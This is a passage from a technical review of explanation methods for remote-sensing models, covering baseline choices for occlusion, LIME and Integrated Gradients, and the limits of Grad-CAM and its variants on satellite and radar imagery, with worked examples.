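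One study applied PiCo to two multispectral encoders, OlmoEarth and Prithvi-v2, and to DINOv3-Sat, which sees only red, green and blue. It first checked the vectors on independent simulations of real forest sites. For dry matter and water, the projections of the multispectral encoders correlated with the true values at 0.67 to 0.82. For DINOv3-Sat, and for the multispectral encoders with their non-visible bands set to the mean, the correlations were near zero for dry matter and at most 0.18 for water.

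The team inferred that models limited to visible light should struggle to tell dead vegetation from bare soil, and tested this on 1,472 field measurements of ground cover in Australia. Taking away the non-visible bands reduced $R^2$ by these percentages:

| Encoder | Green vegetation | Dry vegetation | Bare ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| OlmoEarth | 11.2 | 20.6 | 20.4 |
| Prithvi-v2 | 6.4 | 18.6 | 20.1 |

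The team made the prediction from the probes, without training anything on the task, and it was correct. However, it was not very risky, because a remote sensing specialist would expect the same result from the physics of short-wave infrared light. A stronger test would use a case where the probes and textbook knowledge lead to different predictions.

The SHAP results come from 28,782 images of German forest, each with one dominant type. The seven coordinates kept 92.8 to 93.8 per cent of the full embedding's accuracy for separating broadleaf forest, conifers and cleared land, but only 70.0 to 83.0 per cent for individual species. The SHAP scores explain the seven-coordinate classifier, so for species they leave out a good part of the information in the full embedding.

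The two encoders captured much of the same physics, such as cleared land having low vegetation cover and leaf area, but led to different explanations. For cleared land, the most important concept was leaf area index with OlmoEarth (0.35 of the total) and chlorophyll with Prithvi-v2 (0.28). For oak and beech, it was leaf water with OlmoEarth and chlorophyll with Prithvi-v2. The leading concept also changed with the output, from structure for forest and cleared land to leaf properties for oak and beech.

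The concept scores were misleading for spruce. Spruce stands usually have more leaf area than pine, but spruce got the lowest leaf-area coordinate of all the conifers with both encoders. She et al. found that spruce also had the lowest raw near-infrared reflectance of the conifers, at 17.9 per cent against 23.3 for pine. In the simulated scenes, low near-infrared reflectance goes with sparse foliage, but earlier research suggests that real spruce is dark because its dense crowns shade themselves. Anyone who read the coordinate as a measurement of leaf area would wrongly conclude that spruce has thin foliage.

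## Choosing what replaces a removed pixel or band

A trained network expects a complete tile, so a user can't leave out the near-infrared band or one corner of a field. Occlusion, LIME and most forms of SHAP therefore fill the gap with replacement values, and DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients compare the tile with a whole replacement image. Grad-CAM is the only one of these methods that needs no replacement.

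*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) groups layer-wise relevance propagation with Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient, as methods with a built-in replacement value. That value is normally zero.

### How the replacement value changes the explanation

In a linear model with output $y=\sum_i w_ix_i$, it seems obvious that input $i$ contributes $w_ix_i$. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, point out that this is true only if the replacement value is zero. For a replacement value $x'_i$, the contribution is

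$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-x'_i)$$

Suppose a model's logit for "water" falls by 10 for each unit of near-infrared reflectance, and a lake pixel has a reflectance of 0.01. If the replacement value is 0 (black), near-infrared gets an attribution of $-10\times0.01=-0.1$, as if it were slight evidence against water. If the replacement is 0.25, roughly what a vegetated region might average, the attribution is $-10\times(0.01-0.25)=+2.4$. The model uses the lake's low near-infrared reflectance as evidence of water, but a black baseline hides this. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes the same failure in photographs, where Integrated Gradients with a black baseline misses the body of a black object.

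Mamalakis and colleagues showed how far the choice can change a map. They trained a network to estimate the global warming signal from one year's map of simulated surface temperatures. For 2022 it predicted a global mean of 15.4°C, and they explained that prediction against four baselines:

| Baseline map | Output on the baseline | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0°C | 15.4 |
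| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3 |
| Year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3 |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6 |

With the zero map as the baseline, most of the credit went to the belt between 55°S and 55°N, a pattern that mainly reflects the warmth of the tropics. With the 1850–1880 map, it went to places such as the Himalayas, eastern Asia and the Southern Ocean, and much of the deep tropics dropped out. Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they shared a baseline. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about which regions matter simply because they used different baselines.

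For classifiers, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced Integrated Gradients, recommends a single baseline that carries no evidence for any class. A user can check this by running the model on the replacement image. A black tile resembles deep clear water, and a land-cover model may well label it water. If the model gives "water" 0.97 for a lake and 0.90 for the black tile, the attribution scores for the lake add up to only 0.07.

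### Zero reflectance and standardised zero

A baseline of zero can mean an average pixel or a black one, depending on how the data were normalised. Attribution software works on the values the network receives, and most training pipelines standardise each band by subtracting its mean $\mu$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma$. For a near-infrared band with $\mu=0.25$ and $\sigma=0.10$, a standardised value of zero corresponds to a reflectance of 0.25, the band's mean, while a reflectance of zero becomes $(0-0.25)/0.10=-2.5$. In a pipeline that only rescales the data, zero means black. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) notes that its "zero image" is grey because of standardisation. Readers therefore need to know the normalisation to tell which baseline a study used.

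Zero reflectance can produce spectra that don't exist. Take a leafy pixel with a red reflectance of 0.04 and a near-infrared reflectance of 0.40:

$$\text{NDVI}=\frac{0.40-0.04}{0.40+0.04}=0.82$$

If an explanation method sets the near-infrared band of a leaf pixel to zero and the red reflectance is 0.04, NDVI becomes $(0-0.04)/(0+0.04)=-1$, its minimum. The red-edge and short-wave infrared bands still look like a leaf. No surface has that combination, so a drop in the model's output combines the effect of losing near-infrared information with the effect of an out-of-distribution input.

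### What happens when the fill is black

Black can fail as a replacement even in an ordinary colour image. Klotz and colleagues blacked out a rectangle covering part of the farmland in a colour tile from DeepGlobe, a set of satellite scenes with half-metre pixels. The model's output for "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99. With most of the tile black, the output was still 0.38.

The farmland still in view can explain why the output did not fall, but it can't explain the rise from 0.90 to 0.99, an increase of about 2.4 in the logit. The model seems to have treated the black rectangle as evidence for farmland, perhaps because it looked like a dark field with straight edges. Occlusion would give the covered patch a score of −0.09, which counts the farmland there as evidence against the farmland class. This single tile was chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often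 such rises occur.

Larger tests on photographs suggest that the problem is common. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16 by 16 pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and ran a ResNet-50 on them. With half of each image missing, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. They also ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, explanations of the same image made with two different colours agreed hardly more than random ones. A LIME map of such a network may therefore depend more on the fill colour than on the image.

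### Constants, blur and values from other scenes

The per-band mean is the simplest improvement on black. It takes no extra computation and keeps each band within its usual range, but it doesn't keep the bands consistent with one another. In the leafy pixel, replacing the near-infrared with 0.25 gives an NDVI of 0.72, which still looks like dense vegetation because the red band is dark. The model may barely react, so the near-infrared band may get a low score.

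LIME's standard software fills each hidden superpixel with its mean colour. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, observe that LIME struggles when the fill resembles what it replaces. This is normal on farmland, where the mean colour of a patch of wheat is close to that of the wheat itself. They also tried eight fixed-colour rules on a photograph of a sticking plaster, and none led LIME to rank the plaster first.

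Blurring has the same weakness. It removes texture, such as rows of trees or a street grid, but leaves the spectrum of a uniform field unchanged. It also leaves a lot of information behind in photographs. Agarwal and Nguyen segmented the bird in 1,000 photographs and filled the segmented area in four ways. A classifier still recognised the species in 26.4 per cent of the images after blurring, 13.3 per cent after greying out, 8.9 per cent after generative inpainting and 4.4 per cent after random noise. Noise removed the most information but produced unrealistic images, which these figures don't take into account.

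Blur does well in other tests. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared baselines for ordinary Integrated Gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs, using a faithfulness score where higher is better. The method scored 0.156 with a zero image, 0.272 with the per-channel mean and 0.304 with a blurred copy. Those photographs usually have a distinct object with its own outline and texture, so the result only weakly supports using blur on land cover.

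Another approach fills the removed band with the same band from a randomly chosen scene and averages the output over many draws. Most SHAP software does this with a set of background samples. Expected Gradients applies the same idea to Integrated Gradients, averaging over many baseline images. Each band then has realistic values and a realistic spatial pattern. This requires more model runs. With 50 draws, the 1,024 coalitions of ten bands need 51,200 runs, or about eight and a half minutes at 100 tiles a second. The combined bands can also still form an impossible spectrum. If the random scene is a lake, the leafy pixel gets a near-infrared value of 0.01 and an NDVI of −0.6.

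### Conditional sampling

Conditional sampling draws the missing band from values that are likely given the bands that remain. If near-infrared $n$ and a red-edge band $e$ follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the missing value has

$$\text{mean}=\mu_n+\rho\,\frac{\sigma_n}{\sigma_e}(e-\mu_e),\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\sigma_n\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

Suppose $\rho=0.98$, both bands have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the means are 0.25 for near-infrared and 0.23 for the red edge. If the red-edge reflectance is 0.38, the missing near-infrared value has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The altered spectrum is realistic but nearly identical to the original.

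The choice of replacement value changes what the scores measure. Suppose a model outputs near-infrared reflectance and ignores the red edge, and the two bands are always identical. If the pixel's value is 0.45 and the average is 0.25, there is 0.20 to divide between the bands. Replacing a removed band with its average, regardless of the other band, gives the whole 0.20 to near-infrared. Replacing it with a value conditional on the other band gives each band 0.10, because either band alone brings the output to 0.45. The red edge then gets half the credit even though the model never uses it. Conditional values therefore suit a user who wants to know which bands carry the information behind an output. Values drawn independently suit one who wants to know which inputs the model uses, but they produce unrealistic spectra.

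The table applies each option to the leafy pixel when the near-infrared is missing.

| Replacement | Near-infrared | NDVI | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.40 | 0.82 | |
| Zero reflectance | 0 | −1 | impossible spectrum |
| Per-band mean | 0.25 | 0.72 | bands may not fit together |
| Blur, inside a uniform field | about 0.40 | about 0.82 | removes texture only |
| Another scene (a lake) | 0.01 | −0.60 | many runs, some impossible spectra |
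| Conditional sample | 0.38 to 0.42 | 0.81 to 0.83 | needs a model of how bands vary together |

### Generative inpainting

An inpainting model fills a hole with content that matches the rest of the picture. Agarwal and Nguyen built one into occlusion and LIME, and found that it worked for filling in the place of an object but not for generating the background around one, where it added feathers and beaks. This weakness matters for LIME because its random masks often hide most of the background.

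Lindl and colleagues repeated the idea with a newer inpainter, LaMa. They measured realism by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features of altered and real images and is lower for closer matches. The distance was 6.7 for LaMa, 30.5 for flat colours and 56.5 for the older inpainter, so a poor generator can be less realistic than a plain fill. LaMa sometimes painted a rose hip back in when a few pixels at its edge were still visible, so the team widened the masks by a few pixels. Explanations made with LaMa scored better on average than LIME's on a test of how well they locate the evidence, but they varied slightly more between runs and took about 12 seconds instead of 4.

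The best evidence for aerial images comes from a study of seal detection. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on drone photographs of Glacier Bay in Alaska and used the image generator Stable Diffusion to paint ice or water over the seals. The detections disappeared in 36 of 44 images. When they used the generator to replace seals with boats, it produced a plausible boat in only 20 images, and the detector still detected a seal in ten of those. Some near-identical boats gave opposite results, with no detection for one and a detection at 0.45 confidence for the other. The difference may come from the detector, the generator or both.

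Stable Diffusion reportedly generates 50,000 images in five days on one graphics processor, or almost nine seconds per image. At that rate, generating 1,000 altered images for a LIME explanation would take about 2.4 hours.

Inpainting suits images of seals on ice because removing a seal leaves an obvious background to restore. A wheat field has no such background, so a good inpainter will fill a hole in it with more wheat. These inpainters also work on three-channel images, so a Sentinel-2 tile would need one that has learned how all its bands vary together.

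### Changing the model instead of the fill

A vision transformer doesn't need a fill, because its input is a list of tokens and the user can delete some of them. Jain and colleagues found that a small transformer mostly kept its predictions when they dropped tokens, while a ResNet changed its predictions even when the blacked-out patches were unimportant. This makes dropping tokens attractive for geospatial encoders such as Prithvi, which learned to reconstruct hidden patches during pretraining. But a token usually covers all bands at one location, so dropping it can't remove a single band. A classification head trained on complete tiles may also perform poorly when tokens are missing.

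Retraining the ResNet on images with half the patches missing also made its predictions much steadier, but the resulting explanation describes the retrained network, not the one already in use.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the network's outputs without changing the network. They fit a small linear layer $R(z)=Wz+b$ to the logits $z$ of altered images, so that the corrected prediction matches the one for the intact image. On medical images, text and tables, this often reduced the bias as much as retraining did, whereas mean replacement gave inconsistent gains. However, the layer is trained to keep the prediction the same even when the alteration has removed real evidence, so the correction may also hide some genuine effects.

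### Clouds, gaps and radar

Clouds distort replacement values computed from an image archive. If clear pixels average 0.08 in red and 0.25 in near-infrared, and a fifth of the archive is cloud with a reflectance of 0.60 in both, the overall means become 0.18 and 0.32. The NDVI of the average pixel then falls from 0.52 to 0.27, from vegetation towards bare soil. Clouds also make all bands rise and fall together, as *Illusion of Explainability* notes, so a conditional sampler fitted to cloudy data will overestimate how well one band predicts another. Computing replacement values from cloud-free pixels is safer, unless the model normally works on cloudy images.

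Sentinel-2 products store zero where the satellite recorded nothing, such as beyond the edge of its track. A model trained on tiles with such gaps may have learned to ignore pixels that are zero in every band, so zero may work as a replacement for a whole pixel. That doesn't make it a safe replacement for a single band, because these gaps affect all bands at once.

In radar images, a patch set to zero can look like a dense town. Analysts usually convert the strength of the echo to decibels, $10\log_{10}$ of the measured value, so 0 dB means a measured value of 1, which is typical of buildings or ships. Most land is far darker, often around −10 dB in the VV channel. The average also depends on the scale. The mean of −10 and −20 dB is −15 dB if the user averages the decibel values, but −12.6 dB if the user averages the echoes and then converts the result.

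A flat patch is also unnatural in radar because, as Klotz and colleagues point out, speckle occurs throughout the image and multiplies the signal. A more realistic fill would multiply the mean echo by random speckle. If the provider has averaged $L$ independent measurements per pixel, the speckle factor has a mean of 1 and a variance of $1/L$, so with four measurements the fill's standard deviation should be about 50 per cent of its mean.

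There is little evidence on how much the choice of replacement matters. In 2023, Taskin and colleagues described explanation work on radar as "exploratory at best". *Explainable Analysis of Deep Learning Methods for SAR Image Classification* (2022) compared eight methods on Sentinel-1 images of cities and found occlusion the least sensitive to small changes in the input, though its maps were coarse. That result doesn't settle which replacement to use, because an explanation can be stable and still depend on a bad replacement.

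### The same choice inside faithfulness tests

Deletion and insertion curves also use replacement values. Ma and colleagues scored five attribution methods with both the per-band mean and zero. Their own method had a deletion area of 0.140 with the mean and 0.076 with zero on Sentinel-2 land cover, and 0.155 and 0.120 on burn scars. Every method had a better deletion score with zero, probably because zero lowers the output faster whatever the ranking. Their method came first with both values, but the order of the others changed. Areas from studies with different replacement values are therefore not comparable. A test can also favor an attribution method that uses the same replacement value. In a crop-mapping comparison, rankings computed with zeros lost part of their lead over random order when the test used other values.

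Klotz and colleagues measured how the fill affects the reliability of one such test, Iterative Removal of Features (IROF). IROF divides the image into segments, removes them in order of their average score and tracks the output as a fraction of its original value. The team rated reliability from 0 to 1, according to whether the metric stays steady under minor disturbances and responds to disruptive ones. On BigEarthNet, a large collection of Sentinel-2 tiles with several labels each, they tried four configurations:

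| Replacement value | Removal order | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Per-band mean | least relevant first | 0.75 |
| Per-band mean | most relevant first | 0.64 |
| Black | most relevant first | 0.61 |
| Uniform values | most relevant first | 0.58 |

Filling with the mean beat filling with black by only 0.03, while reversing the removal order gained 0.11. The team attributes the larger gain to removing the least relevant segments first, which keeps the crucial evidence in place for longer and matters when much of the tile carries the same information. They did not try black or uniform values in that order, so we can't tell whether the choice of fill would matter more or less there.

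## Using Grad-CAM on scenes with several or small objects

Grad-CAM is simple and fast because it needs no replacement values and only one backward pass. Klotz and colleagues measured 0.12 seconds per image and recommend it as a general baseline for scene classification. But it often misses objects when a scene contains several of them, or only small ones. The feature maps are coarse, enlarging them blurs them further, and averaging the gradients can suppress objects that occupy few cells. Papers also call feature maps channels, but these are not spectral bands.

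### How much ground one cell covers

For a tile 224 pixels wide, a ResNet's final feature maps have 7 by 7 cells. In an aerial photograph with half-metre pixels, each cell covers 16 by 16 metres. A car fills about 9 by 4 pixels, or 3.5 per cent of the cell. Several cars parked side by side can share one cell, and the Grad-CAM heatmap can't show which of them mattered.

Bilinear interpolation, the usual way to enlarge the map, blends the values of the nearest cells. A single hot cell becomes a blob 64 pixels wide that fades to zero at the centres of the neighbouring cells. A car that activates one cell therefore produces a highlighted patch 32 metres across, most of it on tarmac.

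The size of Grad-CAM's highlighted area doesn't adjust well to the size of the object. *MultiCAM* (2019), which classifies aircraft in images with half-metre pixels, reports that the highlighted regions left out the nose, tail and wingtips of large aircraft and included a lot of background around small ones. The paper suggests this happens because the part of the image that effectively influences each feature-map cell has a roughly fixed size, which suits only some objects, and because simple interpolation can't undo the complicated mapping from image to feature map.

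### A large object and a small one in different channels

Suppose a 7 by 7 map contains a terminal building that activates 12 cells of one channel and a light aircraft that activates one cell of another. Every active cell has an activation of 1 and a gradient of 1, and all other cells have zero for both. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all 49 cells:

$$w_{\text{terminal}}=\frac{12}{49}\approx0.245,\qquad w_{\text{aircraft}}=\frac{1}{49}\approx0.020$$

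The heat in a cell is the weight times the activation, so the aircraft appears at a twelfth of the terminal's strength. On a colour scale from zero to the map's maximum, that is 8 per cent, which is practically invisible.

The aircraft does matter less to the output in this example. If the class score is the sum of the 13 active cells, the terminal contributes 12 and the aircraft 1. But the total heat is $12\times12/49$ for the terminal and $1/49$ for the aircraft, a ratio of 144 to 1, because the number of active cells affects both the weight and the area of the heat.

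This fading depends on the network. A ResNet averages each final map over its $Z$ cells and feeds the averages into a linear layer with one weight $v_p$ per channel, so the class score is

$$Y^c=\sum_p v_p\,\frac1Z\sum_{j,k}A^p_{jk}$$

The gradient is then $v_p/Z$ in every cell, whether or not the cell is active, so averaging over the cells does not change it. If the two channels have the same $v_p$, the terminal and the aircraft get equal heat. Small objects fade again if the software reads the last convolution's output before the final ReLU, because the ReLU blocks the gradient in inactive cells. Older networks such as VGG and AlexNet put several fully connected layers after the feature maps, so their gradients can vary from cell to cell and small objects can fade there too.

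### Two objects in the same channel

Klotz and colleagues analyse a different case, with two objects of the same class that activate separate regions of one channel. Each region covers $N$ cells. The gradient is $\nabla_1$ throughout the first region, $\nabla_2$ throughout the second and zero elsewhere, so the channel gets the weight

$$w_p=\frac{N}{Z}\,(\nabla_1+\nabla_2)$$

Because this one number multiplies the whole channel, the two objects' contributions merge and the map loses the detail needed to tell them apart.

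Suppose two objects each cover $N=4$ of the $Z=49$ cells in a feature map, with activations of 1 and gradients of 1 and 0.2. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the whole map, which gives a weight of 0.098, so both objects get the same heat of 0.098 even though the model relied five times as much on the first. If the second gradient is −0.5, the weight is still positive (0.041), so an object that counts against the class appears as evidence for it. If the second gradient is −1, the weight is zero and both objects disappear from the map.

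### Why Grad-CAM marked one aeroplane out of five

To illustrate their argument, Klotz and colleagues cite a reported scene with five aeroplanes in which Grad-CAM marked only one. The derivation doesn't explain that result. If the five aeroplanes activate the same channel equally, they all get the same heat, whatever their gradients are. Averaging the gradients can make unequal objects look equal or remove them all, but it can't single out one of five equally activated aeroplanes.

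The derivation also requires gradients that differ between regions, but they can't differ in the final maps of the ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 that Klotz and colleagues used. Their experiments use land-cover scenes, so they don't test the claim about separate objects.

A Grad-CAM map of several aeroplanes may appear to show only one for several reasons. One aeroplane may activate the channel much more strongly than the others. If the activations are 1.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1, a normal colour scale shows only the first. Aeroplanes parked at different angles may also activate different channels, which have different weights. Or the aeroplanes may be so close together that a coarse map merges them into one blob.

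Huang, Sun and colleagues (2022), whom Klotz and colleagues cite for the scene, favour an explanation based on the network's features. In *Better Visual Interpretation for Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, they argue that training for classification alone doesn't make a network keep the important information about every object, since one aeroplane may be enough to recognise an airport. Their network, ECR-CAM, has an extra module that must reconstruct the input image from the features, which pushes the features to represent all the objects. They report better classification and more accurate object localization.

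If this diagnosis is right, the map that highlighted one aeroplane may have been faithful, because the classifier relied mostly on that one. ECR-CAM would then produce a fuller map by changing the model, which is useful for someone who can retrain but doesn't explain a classifier already in use.

To narrow down the cause, a user can multiply gradients by activations cell by cell, without averaging, and check whether the other four aeroplanes are still cold on the map. If they are, averaging isn't the cause. The user can then cover four aeroplanes at a time to test whether the remaining one is sufficient for the output, though the result may depend on what fills the covered areas. Covering only one at a time is less informative, since the other four may keep the output high.

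### Variants that weight the gradients differently

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2018), in *Grad-CAM++*, start from the same kind of example as the terminal and the aircraft. Their three channels have 15, 4 and 2 active cells out of 80, so Grad-CAM gives them weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. Their method replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

$$w_p=\sum_{j,k}\alpha^p_{jk}\,\text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^p_{jk}}\right)$$

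They derive $\alpha$ from second and third derivatives. For a network with only linear and ReLU layers after the feature maps, and with the exponential of the class score as the output, it simplifies to

$$\alpha^p_{jk}=\frac{1}{2+g^p_{jk}\sum_{a,b}A^p_{ab}}$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the class score before the exponential, and $\alpha$ is zero where $g$ is zero. The terminal then gets a weight of $12/(2+12)=0.857$ and the aircraft $1/(2+1)=0.333$, leaving out a factor common to both. The aircraft appears at 39 per cent of the terminal's strength instead of 8. The gain depends on the scale of the gradients, though. If they are 0.01 instead of 1, the aircraft is back at 9 per cent.

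Other variants treat the same example differently. XGrad-CAM averages the gradients with the activations as weights, so inactive cells don't dilute the result. Ablation-CAM sets one channel to zero at a time and uses the relative drop in the class score, which takes one model run per channel. HiResCAM has no channel weights at all and multiplies gradients by activations in each cell:

$$L_{jk}=\sum_p\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^p_{jk}}\,A^p_{jk}$$

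LayerCAM does the same after setting negative gradients to zero.

| Method | Weight, terminal | Weight, aircraft | Aircraft's heat relative to terminal's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.245 | 0.020 | 8% |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.923 | 0.077 | 8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.857 | 0.333 | 39% |
| XGrad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| HiResCAM, LayerCAM | none | none | 100% |

HiResCAM and LayerCAM also distinguish the two objects within one channel, giving them heats of 1 and 0.2. XGrad-CAM still assigns that channel a single weight, so it gives both objects equal heat.

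*Median-Pooling Grad-CAM* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2021), a variant designed for overhead scenes, replaces the mean of the gradients with the median, which a few extreme gradients can't distort. It wouldn't help with the aircraft. At least 37 of the 49 gradients in each channel are zero, so a median over the whole map is zero for both objects.

There is little evidence on which CAM variant is most faithful for overhead images. Su, Zhang and colleagues compared variants for extracting geographic objects in 2022, but Klotz and colleagues cite that work as an example of an evaluation limited to localization, which measures how well a map covers the objects. If the model used only one aeroplane out of five, a map covering all five would score higher than a map covering just that one, but it would be a worse explanation of the model's prediction.

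### Sharper maps from earlier layers

A method has to use earlier layers to get smaller cells, because changing the weights doesn't affect cell size. In a ResNet with a 224-pixel input, the four stages produce grids of 56, 28, 14 and 7 cells a side, so at half-metre resolution the cells are 2, 4, 8 and 16 metres wide. The early stages have fine detail but respond to edges and textures of every kind, so their maps are noisy. LayerCAM combines maps from several stages, but according to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of explanation methods, its maps still don't cover all the target regions.

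Cai and Abhayaratne (2025) report in *Region-CAM* that existing methods still highlight only parts of large objects and too much background around small ones, and that LayerCAM produces several disconnected peaks on a single object. Their method handles gradients and features separately. It sums the positive gradients over the channels of each layer, then across layers. It then clusters early-layer features into superpixels and averages the gradient map within each superpixel, so that the heat follows the outlines of objects.

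The test was weakly supervised segmentation, in which researchers have only image-level labels and use class activation maps as draft masks. The usual measure is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas by their combined area and averages the result over classes. On the PASCAL VOC training photographs, Region-CAM scored 60.12 per cent and the original CAM scored 46.51 per cent. On the larger MS COCO validation set, Region-CAM scored 36.38 per cent and the original CAM scored 20.15 per cent.

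These gains may not carry over to satellite images, or to explaining a model's predictions. Region-CAM assumes that all points in a superpixel have the same meaning. In a wheat field, early-layer features may group the entire field into one superpixel, and averaging would then spread the heat from one informative corner over all of it. The map would follow the field boundary neatly but hide that the model used only the corner.

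*Shape Activated CAM Learning for Weakly Supervised Remote Sensing Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes a method for overhead images. Like ECR-CAM, it trains the network to produce better class activation maps. The maps are sensitive to the shapes of the targets, which helps to separate densely packed objects. The method improved on the previous best method's mIoU by 7.9 per cent on NWPU VHR-10 and 3.3 per cent on iSAID, two collections of overhead images with labelled objects.

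### Telling similar aircraft apart

*MultiCAM* combines maps for several classes, not several objects. Each of its tiles shows one centred aircraft, which the network must assign to one of 17 similar-looking types. The original CAM, Grad-CAM's predecessor, weights the feature maps with the linear layer's weights for the predicted type, so a wrong prediction gives a map for the wrong type. *MultiCAM* adds the maps of all 17 types together, keeps the image pixels where the sum exceeds 20 per cent of its maximum, blacks out the rest and trains a second network on the result. This gave better accuracy than masking with the ordinary CAM.

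The summed map is useful for finding an aircraft but doesn't explain any one output. Two models that always predict the same probabilities can have different MultiCAM maps, because adding the same number to a channel's weight for all 17 types leaves every softmax probability unchanged but adds 17 times that number to the channel's weight in the sum.

*Finer-CAM*, a 2025 method tested on ordinary photographs, explains the difference between a class and the classes that resemble it. Suppose an engine channel has a weight of 0.9 for one aircraft type and 0.2 for a similar one, while a wing channel has a weight of 0.8 for both. The explanation would then emphasize the engine more than the wing.

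| Map | Engine weight | Wing weight |
|---|---|---|
| CAM for the first type | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Sum over both types | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Difference between the types | 0.7 | 0 |

Only the difference between the two types' weights shows that the engines distinguish them. Taking the difference also cancels any number added to both weights. This looks like the more promising idea for fine distinctions in overhead images, such as between ship or aircraft types, though the evidence so far comes from ordinary photographs.

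### Radar images

Grad-CAM and its variants can also localize radar targets poorly. In *Self-Matching CAM*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2021) compared heatmaps for two randomly chosen radar images of military vehicles. Those from Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and Score-CAM (which weights each channel by the model's output when that channel is used to mask the image) spread well beyond the vehicle, while those from Grad-CAM++ and Ablation-CAM covered only parts of it. They attribute this to radar images' low resolution, low signal-to-noise ratio and many interference spots.

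Their remedy uses the image itself. They shrink the radar image $I$ to the size of the feature maps, rescale it to values between 0 and 1 to get $\tilde I$, and multiply it into each map:

$$\hat A^p_{jk}=A^p_{jk}\,\tilde I_{jk}$$

The weights can come from any CAM method. If the final maps are very small, the method enlarges them and shrinks the image to an intermediate size to preserve more of the target's detail. Shrinking the image also takes only one operation, whereas Score-CAM enlarges every channel separately. The team argues that each enlargement introduces irrelevant information.

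Feng and colleagues tested Self-Matching CAM on MSTAR, a standard collection of radar images of vehicles. When they kept only the region each method highlighted, the network lost much less confidence with Self-Matching CAM than with the other methods.

However, the sharp outlines come partly from the radar image rather than the network. Suppose a feature map has an activation of 0.8 on both a vehicle and its radar shadow, and the rescaled brightness is 0.9 on the vehicle and 0.05 on the shadow. Multiplying the two gives modified activations of 0.72 and 0.04. If the network recognised vehicles by the shape of their shadows, the map would still show almost nothing on the shadows. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also gives dark areas little weight, even when the network relies on them.

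### Segmentation and detection

For a segmentation model, the user takes the gradient of the class logit, averaged over the fixed pixel set $M$, with respect to a chosen layer. The choice of layer decides whether the map is informative. Many segmentation networks end with a layer that computes each pixel's logit as a weighted sum of the channels at that pixel, $z_c=b_c+\sum_p v_pA^p$. The gradient for channel $p$ is then $v_p/|M|$ inside $M$ and zero outside it, and averaging over all $Z$ pixels gives $v_p/Z$. The Grad-CAM map becomes

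$$L^c=\text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{z_c-b_c}{Z}\right)$$

This is the model's logit map, shifted and rescaled. It doesn't depend on the set $M$, so it is the same whether the user asked about one false alarm or the whole scene. Such a heatmap will closely match the predicted mask but won't show what evidence the model used.

A deeper layer avoids this circularity. In a U-Net, the usual choice is the bottleneck, where the feature maps are smallest. Grad-CAM maps from this layer can show that a model used the surroundings of a pixel, but they are coarse. They also miss any evidence that passes through the U-Net's skip connections, which carry fine detail from early layers straight to the output side.

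Detectors need the cell-by-cell variants more than classifiers do. The class score of one box depends mainly on the features in and around that box, so the gradients elsewhere are close to zero. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the whole image into one weight per channel and applies that weight everywhere, so it also highlights other animals or vehicles that activate the same channels, although they had little effect on that box. Multiplying the gradient and the activation in each cell keeps the highlighted area near the box.

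*On Thin Ice* (2025) describes this approach for a Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, that detects animals in aerial images. The team explained each predicted class score with HiResCAM and LayerCAM. They chose these over Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ for their higher spatial fidelity, because the animals are often small, low in contrast or partly hidden. They took the maps from the last block of the network's backbone, where a cell typically covers 32 by 32 pixels. An animal 20 pixels long may lie inside one cell, so the map can show that the detector used that spot but not whether it relied on the animal's outline, its colour or the ice beside it.

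### No score for each band

None of these variants can score individual input bands. Each filter in the first convolutional layer computes a weighted sum over all the bands in a small window, so every channel from then on represents a learned pattern rather than a single band such as red or near-infrared. Using an earlier layer sharpens the map but doesn't separate the bands, because they are already mixed in the first layer's output.

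If two crop models respond to the same irrigated fields, their Grad-CAM maps will both show those fields and could be identical, even if one model relies only on near-infrared and the other only on short-wave infrared.

Guided Grad-CAM gives a value for every pixel and band, but its ranking of the bands at each pixel comes entirely from guided backpropagation, a gradient method. It multiplies the guided backpropagation result by the enlarged Grad-CAM map, which has the same value for all bands at a pixel and so can't change their order. For example, if guided backpropagation gives 0.6 for near-infrared and 0.2 for red, multiplying both by a Grad-CAM value of 0.5 gives 0.3 and 0.1.

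Grad-CAM can keep a spectral dimension only if the network keeps one, as some three-dimensional networks for hyperspectral images do. Likewise, it can keep dates separate in networks that convolve over time. For an ordinary two-dimensional network on Sentinel-2 tiles, band scores have to come from a method that works on the input, such as occlusion, Shapley values or Integrated Gradients.

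## Using occlusion, LIME and relevance propagation on land cover that fills the scene

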